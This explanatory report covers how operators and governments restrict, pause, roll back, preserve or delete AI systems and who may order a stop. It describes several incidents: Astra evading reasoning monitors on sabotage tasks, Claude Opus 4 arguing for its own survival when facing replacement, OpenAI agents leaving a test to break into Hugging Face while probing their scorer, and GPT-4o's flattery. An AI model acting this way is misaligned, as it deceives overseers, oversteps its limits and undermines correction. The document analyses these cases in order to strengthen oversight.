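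### Restriction or pause?

A restriction has to work well enough to justify leaving the system on. Suppose a faulty system is expected to do $20,000 of harm over the next month. A pause would prevent all of it and cost $12,000, for a net gain of $8,000. A restriction would cost $3,000, so it is better than the pause if it prevents more than 55 percent of the harm. If the expected harm were $200,000 and the costs were the same, the restriction would have to prevent more than 95.5 percent.

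A restriction that sometimes fails can therefore be the right response to a moderate harm, such as a chatbot's bad advice on houseplants or tax forms. If one failure could be catastrophic, the operator should rely on a restriction only with strong evidence that it holds. The operator also has to know where the dangerous behaviour comes from. Removing the coding agent's write access works if the agent does damage only by changing files. If nobody knows how the agent got a password, staff can't tell which permission to remove, and they should pause the agent while they find out.

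Restrictions and pauses can also work together. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it introduced isolated test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Work that already met them could continue, so teams had a reason to put the restrictions in place quickly.

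A restriction gives false assurance when people judge it by its announcement or by the route they are watching. It can also weaken without anyone changing it. Many of Astra's safeguards depend on monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded at certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall, but a monitor that worked on the previous model may miss more on this one.

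Before announcing a restriction, operators should have people who didn't build it try to reach the blocked function through every app, website and account type. They should repeat the test whenever the model or the product changes. In a few days, nine reporters used photographs of themselves to show that Grok's restriction did not cover the chatbot.

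## Freezing, storing and rolling back weights

Every test of a restriction goes out of date when the underlying model changes, but an operator can postpone this by freezing the model's weights. People also use "freezing" for a different measure, weight preservation, in which a developer withdraws a model and stores its weights unchanged. Unlike a stored model, which may have no users, a model with frozen weights may be serving millions of people. A developer can roll back to an earlier version only if it has stored that version's weights.

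### Why test results expire

Developers normally freeze a model before evaluators test it, so the results hold only for that version. The next version needs its own tests, even if the update looks minor. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof and experiments showing that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update. Two models can answer every test question identically but have different weights, so the same further training may change them differently.

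If a system's weights change while people use it, test results start to go out of date on the first day of use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, could drift without anyone attacking it. CodeBot might learn about software exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and it might refuse less often because most people who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose. New learning changes the same weights that hold the effects of safety training, so it can gradually overwrite those effects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the loss of a "last-mover advantage", since safety measures would no longer have the final influence on a model.

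Such drift can be slow enough to escape notice. Suppose evaluators find that CodeBot helps with 1 in 100 requests for malware, and each month of learning raises that rate by a quarter. After a year, it helps with about 15 in 100. The Oxford Martin article suggests a drift bound, a limit on how far a system may move from its evaluated state before someone has to test it again. If the limit is an increase of 2 in 100 over the original test, CodeBot reaches it in month 5. An operator who compares each month only with the one before won't see an increase that large until month 11, when CodeBot already helps with nearly 12 in 100.

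If a system learns from everything, frequent testing may make it better at passing the tests without making it safer. The operator can avoid this by copying the weights, testing the copy and discarding it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes evaluating how a system's behaviour develops over many sessions, partly in a sandbox before release. Sandbox tests could reveal drift before it affects customers, although they can't reproduce everything customers will do.

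Freezing CodeBot in month 5 would stop the drift but leave it with the bad habits it had already learned. To remove them, the operator would need a stored copy of the version that evaluators tested. Restoring that copy would also discard anything useful CodeBot had learned since.

### What a freeze leaves free to change

A system can behave differently from one day to the next even though its weights stay the same. The coding agent depends on several other parts that a weight freeze doesn't touch:

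| Part | How it could change the agent's behaviour | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent saves a note that a customer's tests are optional, and follows it in later sessions | Delete the note, or stop the agent from saving new ones |
| Standing instructions | An employee removes the line telling the agent to ask before it changes files | Keep every version, and require approval for changes |
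| Tools | A customer connects the agent to a payment account | Block new connections until someone has reviewed them |
| Connected software | Someone adds malicious instructions to a website that the agent reads | Watch for misuse, or cut off access to the site |

Memory is much easier to correct than weights, because staff can delete a bad note but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that a model has learned. But a fault in memory can last beyond one session, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory bank. An operator that freezes the weights to prevent changes in a model's goals or values should therefore also stop the copies from writing to shared memory.

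Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has frozen anything. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system in use. Version numbers would help if they covered the instructions, filters and hosting as well as the weights.

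The main drawback of a freeze is that known faults stay in the model and its information goes out of date. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March, and it may repeat a mistake that a customer has corrected repeatedly. This is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if researchers discover in April that a popular library has a security hole and CodeBot goes on recommending it. If the freeze covers only the weights, the operator can still add a warning to the standing instructions or let CodeBot look up current documentation. Freezing those parts too makes the system more predictable but harder to repair.

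### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a way to keep improving an AI model without seeking permission each time. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a plan of future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA updated in August 2025, asks for three parts:

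- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and how the device should perform afterwards.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks set beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover updates that people approve one by one and also changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

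Suppose a company sells a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The authorised version finds 90 percent of cases. The company's plan lets it retrain the program on pictures from new cameras, as long as the new version finds at least 90 percent of cases both among people with lighter skin and among people with darker skin. The company tests the new version on 1,000 melanoma photographs that it kept out of training, 900 of lighter skin and 100 of darker skin. The new version finds 95 percent of the melanomas on lighter skin and 85 percent of those on darker skin.

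Overall, the updated program finds 940 cases, 40 more than before, but the company can't release it under the plan because it does worse on darker skin. An overall pass mark alone would have allowed the release. The company can retrain the program with more photographs of darker skin and test it again, or apply for a separate authorisation. This protection means patients with lighter skin wait longer for better detection.

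The plan has legal force once the FDA has authorised it. The agency says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and that it could ask a court to order the device seized or its sale stopped. The law also prevents a series of small approved changes from lowering the standard that the next product has to meet. A manufacturer that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to an older one with a plan must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

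This method would be harder to apply to a general chatbot. The melanoma program does one thing, so its maker can list the likely changes and decide how to test each one. People use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and its developer can't set a pass mark for a fault it hasn't thought of.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had no pass mark for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. The company then monitored early use and feedback for two days. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

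By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The full update was live for roughly four days on a service that 500 million people used each week.

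The fault came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. In this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

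OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests that a new version had to pass before release measured it. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the model had just been trained to win. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

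The testers' unease was weak evidence, but little evidence was needed to justify a delay. Users would have kept the version they already had, and if the testers had been wrong, they would have missed a few weeks of modest improvements. Releasing the update exposed hundreds of millions of people to a model that encouraged some of them to act on impulse or trust their delusions. OpenAI said it would let personality and behaviour problems block future releases, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add tests for flattery, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even minor changes. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

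A rollback only restores the old version, with whatever flaws it had. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry and that fixing it would require deeper changes in how companies develop and train their models. The update OpenAI rolled back was also meant to improve the model's use of memory and its knowledge of recent events, and OpenAI presumably lost those improvements too. But users had a working model in the meantime, so OpenAI could repair the update without hurrying.

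### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

OpenAI needed a version that was only days out of date. Investigators might want one from years earlier, for example to find out when a dangerous habit first appeared. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons for concern about retiring a model:

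- Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, and when the testers left it no ethical way to do so, it sometimes turned to harmful ones.
- Some users value a particular model, even after a more capable one appears.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
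- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

The promise covers storage but not continued use. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing a model is far cheaper, since nobody has to keep servers ready to run it. The promise therefore preserves the option of bringing a model back, but users and outside researchers have no access to it until the company does so.

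When retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic published a support page in response.

Anthropic has since changed the promise in two ways. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows deletion in "extreme cases", such as when the law requires it. Anthropic also says there that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. A bankrupt company might otherwise lose or sell its archive.

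Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to outside developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that the company chose this model because researchers find it interesting and many users are fond of it. The company has not promised to keep other retired models available. When Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were due to retire in June 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (2026) described the preservation policy as "being tested in real time".

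Other developers appear to have promised less, at least when Anthropic made its commitment. Mowshowitz (2025) praised it in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as going beyond anything he had seen at other companies. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* also welcomed it and expressed a wish that other leading developers would follow. OpenAI has sometimes withdrawn a model gradually. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it left the model available to outside developers for the time being, but keeping a model in use for longer is not a promise to keep its weights. Open-weight models hardly need such a promise, since anyone who has downloaded one can store it.

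### Whether to keep a dangerous model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for preserving model weights, but he thinks the company should not have promised it. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), he imagines that a future Claude model has been in use for some time when someone discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to switch it off at once. If the company then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or another AI system might copy them out of the company. He argues that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless when the danger is severe enough.

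A reader replied in a comment on the essay that Anthropic could move such a model to a secure facility with no internet connection. Researchers there could study how the dangerous behaviour arose, and the company could set a date for deleting the weights so that the risk of theft would not last forever.

A company that stores the weights of a dangerous model should set a date for deleting them, based on when the expected damage from theft will exceed the value of studying the model. Suppose the chance of theft is 0.1 percent a year and a theft would do 5,000 of damage, so the expected damage is 5 a year. If studying the model is worth 30 in the first year, 10 in the second and 2 in the third, the company should keep the weights for two years and then delete them. It should check these estimates again before deleting them. If many other models have the same dangerous ability by then, a theft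 would add little harm, and the company might as well keep the weights. If the storage facility turns out to be less secure than the company thought, it should delete them sooner.

Deleting the weights also protects less than it seems to. It works only if the company destroys every copy, including backups and copies on cloud partners' servers. It does nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen, and a company that keeps the training data and code could build a similar model again.

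The philosopher Bradford Saad shares much of Häggström's concern. In *Model weight preservation*, he argues that nobody would believe an absolute promise to keep every model no matter how dangerous it proved, and that a promise with exceptions for safety is more credible. Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, which partly addresses this, though its only example is a legal requirement.

Häggström also rejects storing weights as a way to keep models from resisting being switched off. He says a company that has to adopt a policy for fear of provoking its AI should never have developed and deployed that AI. This is a strong argument against releasing such a model, but a much weaker one for deleting the weights of a model that already exists, because the other reasons for keeping them still apply.

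Saad has a different doubt about that idea, which is that a stored copy may not give a model anything it could reasonably care about. He compares weights with DNA. If someone stored your DNA and used it after your death to create a person with the same genes, you would not have survived. Likewise, if an AI system has interests at all, they might belong to the particular machine that runs the model or to a single conversation, and neither survives because a file exists elsewhere. An AI system that reasoned this way would not find the promise reassuring. Keeping all the machines would be far too expensive. Saad therefore suggests five cheaper additions:

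1. Keep the first machine that ran the model, since every later copy descends from it.
2. Start or end every conversation on one machine that the company keeps, so that part of each conversation survives.
3. Encourage models to identify with something that outlasts the deletion of a single copy.
4. Train models to want their weights preserved, and then preserve them.
5. Ask models about preservation in their retirement interviews, after explaining the competing views.

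The first three depend on disputed theories of what it takes to survive. Saad questions the fourth, because a company could just as easily train a model to want two and two to make four. The fifth seems the most worthwhile because it takes little effort and doesn't assume that any of the theories is right. In Saad's conversations, two Claude models reported that they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such reports are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything, since they can change with the wording of the question.

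He expects the promise to matter mostly as a precedent for treating AI systems well. For an operator, the practical reasons for storing a model are stronger, because investigators can use it whether or not it has interests, as long as the company also saved the software and settings it ran with.

### Deletion on a regulator's order

A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept photos it said it would delete when users deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it had taken from users without their express consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

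Deleting a model's weights is the only measure in this section that nobody can reverse. A company that rolls back a model by mistake can reinstall the newer version the next day. If a regulator orders deletion by mistake, the company has to train a new model, perhaps without the data that made the old one useful, and investigators can no longer examine the original.

The order was still reasonable in Everalbum's case. The FTC's complaint was about how the company had obtained and used the photographs, so leaving it with the models would have let it keep the benefit. Nobody needed to study the models to find out what had gone wrong. With an agent that has broken into another company's network, the weights may be the best evidence of why it did so, and deleting them early could make the next such agent harder to stop. In that case, a regulator could order the company to stop using the model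 at once, move a single copy offline and destroy the rest. It could then order the company to delete the last copy when investigators have finished with it.

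## Who may order a stop

The FTC could make Everalbum delete its models because the agency accused the company of misleading consumers, which US law already forbade. Few laws give anyone the power to halt an AI system just because it is dangerous. If the company behind the coding agent kept it running, customers could block the agent's access to their own files, but it is hard to name an official who could make the company switch the agent off for everyone.

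### Four questions about any stop

Perez breaks the problem into four questions:

1. What can people halt, at what point, how quickly, and with what damage?
2. Who has the authority to halt it, and over whose objections?
3. What evidence is enough?
4. Whose knowledge counts in making the decision or disputing it?

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, where the danger is visible and recognising it takes no expertise. Railways needed more elaborate rules. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from drivers to gatekeepers, had to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop and, if no further signal came, treat its absence as a sign of danger. Passengers on modern British trains have less authority. If someone pulls the alarm between stations, the driver decides whether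 to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

An AI agent is harder to stop because several companies may control parts of it. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

| Where to intervene | What can go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Other software still carries out instructions the model has already given | The model's developer |
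| The agent's connections to tools | The agent tries again or finds another route | The company using the agent |
| The server that runs the agent's software | The software can start again elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The servers that run the model | The agent's software keeps running, with commands already sent | The model's developer |
| The processors | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
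| The electricity supply | The power cut may corrupt the logs | A utility or data centre |

Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the processors or the electricity supply.

### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He developed his categories from 80 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez set the rules for settling their disagreements before applying those rules to the whole set, and decided many of the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

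In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later repair or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The other 241 incidents ended in five ways:

- A company decided to stop the system (76).
- A government agency ordered it (58).
- A court ordered it (41).
- A platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34).
- A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time (32).

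Kill switches in the literal sense therefore accounted for only 13 percent of the stops.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, is one of his examples of missing authority, because no institution had the job of suspending it when evidence of its errors appeared. His examples of missing technology include a Tesla that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.

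The finding about authority is less reliable than the count of stops. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. The corresponding kappa scores, which adjust for chance agreement, were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He has no agreement rate for the split between missing authority and missing technology.

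That split also depends heavily on a rule he set beforehand. He counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because he judged that the law mainly lacked a duty to take them down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, missing authority would outnumber missing technology by only about 175 to 126.

For systems that act on their own, the result reverses, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. But 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so we can infer little from them about coding agents.

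The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. It is unlikely to include cases where a company quietly stopped an agent before it did damage, so 80 percent probably overstates how often dangerous systems keep running. The study is better evidence about how stops happen. Systems were usually stopped because an institution decided to stop them, so a law that requires only a working off switch would leave out much of what has mattered in practice.

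### European and Asian laws

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or to be able to stop one. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed provisions and divides them among several parties.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let a human overseer interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. A company that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could be dangerous, and must inform the supplier and the national regulator. That company has to judge the danger largely from the supplier's instructions.

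Regulators can order a supplier to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, but they cannot switch it off themselves. A recall can include disabling the system. The supplier normally has up to 15 working days to comply before the regulator takes its own measures. That may be soon enough for a biased hiring program, but an agent copying a customer database would finish long before the deadline.

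The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A coding agent might not count as high-risk even then.

The European Commission has a separate power to require developers of the general-purpose models underneath such systems to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the Act's strongest power for a case like the coding agent, where the fault lies in a model that many companies use. The Act does not set out an emergency procedure for using this power.

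South Korea gives the head of any central government agency a more direct power to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The agency head may ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency could ask for a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

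Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

### The United States in December 2026

The US government has no law designed for stopping a dangerous AI system. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. This part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 taken offline a week after the order, it used export controls.

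The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would create a dedicated power to order a stop. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system.

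The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger, after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
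- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users, and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

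The trigger is not well designed. The Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, so clear evidence that an agent was about to attack a hospital would not be enough unless its preparations already counted as an incident. But concealment and loss of control have no minimum level of harm, so an agent that hid a trivial mistake from its monitor could qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent a drastic response, but it leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

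Supporters quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argue that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems, and that developers who can will win customers in riskier markets. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican congressman Brett Guthrie also favours requiring a kill switch, although he and Lieu oppose slowing AI development.

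The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in January. Its prospects may then improve, since Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will then control both chambers, though what they will do about AI is still unclear.

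State laws mostly require companies to report incidents. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives the report the power to halt the model. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required a shutdown capability. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems that the state buys.

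Congress might also limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from adding duties on developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The White House has also opposed state laws of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the administration objected.

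### The Hugging Face intrusion

The power to order a stop is of limited use when nobody knows whose system is responsible, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents found that they could communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored their test.

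Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before anyone traced it to OpenAI. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and that OpenAI identified its models' involvement on July 21.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems without anyone's permission. But it could not switch them off, so it could not have prevented them from attacking someone else. A government order would not have helped at that stage either, because officials would not have known which company to send it to.

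Developers could shorten this gap by monitoring what their agents do outside the company, as OpenAI has since begun to do. They could also run a 24-hour contact point where a victim could send records of an attack and ask whether the agents belonged to the developer. This would be a small burden compared with several more days of uncertainty.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the intrusion as an example of the danger, but their bill might not have covered it. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the intrusion began inside a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company would have a reasonable counterargument.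 The company could also argue that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders. Congress could settle both points by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, and by covering systems in internal use.

### Comparing the possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, once it knows the system is its own | Knows the model best, but may not see the harm to outsiders | Loses revenue and reputation by stopping | Could hide a fault, or cut off a customer for commercial reasons |
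| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Depends largely on what developers disclose | Has no product to sell, but may face political pressure | Could use a stop to punish a company or bargain with it |
| Court | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Depends on what the parties present | Has no stake in the product, but acts only if someone brings a case | Lower, because judges give reasons and the parties can appeal |
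| Infrastructure provider | Minutes, once it knows what to cut off | Sees accounts and traffic, but often not their purpose | Earns money from the customer, and may also compete with it | Could cut off a rival, or many customers who have done nothing wrong |

The developer has to be able to act first, because nobody else can usually switch off a hosted model within minutes. It also has the strongest reason to hesitate. Suppose a faulty agent does $10,000 of damage an hour. There is a 70 percent chance that its developer decides to stop it after one hour. Otherwise, it runs for 72 hours until a regulator orders a stop. The average damage is 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $720,000 = $223,000. Halving the developer's response time would save only $3,500 on average, while halving the regulator's would save $108,000.

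Regulators can act quickly in fields where the law has prepared them to. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the type in March 2019, two days after China did. The US order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause. Aviation regulators can also rely on independent crash investigators and airlines' own engineers to check what a manufacturer tells them. AI regulators are only beginning to build that expertise. Under the EU's rules, a company that uses a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident first to the supplier and then to the regulator. Perez recommends informing both at the same time, which would give the supplier less opportunity to shape the regulator's first impression.

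Courts are better at reviewing a stop than at ordering one in an emergency. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced its order with another to the same effect. Regulators who halt every AI agent because one has misbehaved should expect a similar challenge, and will have a stronger case if they can show that the others share the fault.

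Infrastructure providers are most useful when the developer refuses to act, can't act, or is unknown. But they may not cooperate without a legal duty to do so. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Perez proposes letting a regulator order these providers to interrupt particular agents when serious harm is imminent. The regulator would give reasons for each order and disturb other customers as little as possible. The order would expire after a short period unless the regulator showed again that it was necessary, and the affected company could ask for a prompt review.

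Those limits matter because a government could misuse an emergency power, and officials may also be wrong. The Fable 5 order, which had no end date, would not have met Perez's conditions. Giving the power to more officials also gives an attacker more people to impersonate. Providers therefore need a way to check that an order is genuine without relying on the agent they have been told to stop.

These institutions need different amounts of evidence because their stops would differ in length and breadth. A customer who sees the coding agent use a stray password should be free to cut off its access to the customer's own files at once, on suspicion alone. The developer should need somewhat more evidence before stopping the agent for everyone, and a regulator should need still more before overruling a developer that wants to keep the agent running. If the regulator wants to keep the agent off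 for months, it should have to defend the decision before a judge.

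## Lifting an intervention or making it permanent

A judge deciding whether to keep a coding agent off for another three months will want to know what would end the stop. The regulator can answer more clearly if it stopped the agent to settle a particular question, such as whether the agent will still use a password it finds by accident, because both sides then know what evidence to bring. "When the agent is safe" doesn't work as a condition because nobody can prove it.

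Lifting an intervention requires someone to gather the supporting evidence, bring the system back in stages and watch it more closely than before. The order imposing the intervention should expire on a set date unless renewed, and someone outside the company should check the developer's response to it.

### How long to watch a returning system

Suppose the agent misused a password in one session out of 2,000 before the pause, and the company believes it has repaired the fault. To be 95 percent confident that a rate is below 1 in N, the company needs about 3 × N sessions without an incident, which here means 6,000. An unrepaired agent would get through that many by luck only about 5 percent of the time:

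**(1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.05**

If the agent normally handles 20,000 sessions a day, reaching 6,000 sessions takes 30 days at 1 percent of the usual traffic and three days at 10 percent. The company should therefore set the condition in sessions, not days. A two-week test at 1 percent would cover only 2,800 sessions, and an unrepaired agent would pass it about one time in four.

If monitors catch only half of the incidents, the company needs 12,000 sessions instead of 6,000 to be equally sure that the repair worked. The test can also miss a partial repair. An agent whose rate of misuse has only halved would pass the 6,000-session test 22 percent of the time, so the closer monitoring should continue for a while after every customer has access again.

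The company also has to decide what happens if the date passes without a decision. If people could repair the damage from a mistaken restart, the stop should lapse, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to give reasons. If the damage could be permanent, the system should stay off until a second date, when someone senior must either restore it or withdraw it permanently.

### OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026

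Twice within about five weeks, OpenAI had to decide how to restart after a pause. Both pauses concerned training and the company's own use of its models, so customers lost no service, but knowing when to resume is the same problem for deployed systems.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Resumed after OpenAI tightened security and widened its monitoring |
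| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Went ahead after a period of smaller runs and tests |
| A run in which an agent got round the internet restrictions | From September 20 | OpenAI will not resume training that model |
| Other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About September 25 to October 1 | Resumed after tests and repairs |
| Live internet access during frontier training | No end date | Still barred when OpenAI described the policy on October 23 |

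OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. While the largest run was paused, OpenAI used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It also moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. This was a sensible order, but OpenAI said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before the large run and did not say what result would be enough. It let the run go ahead on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

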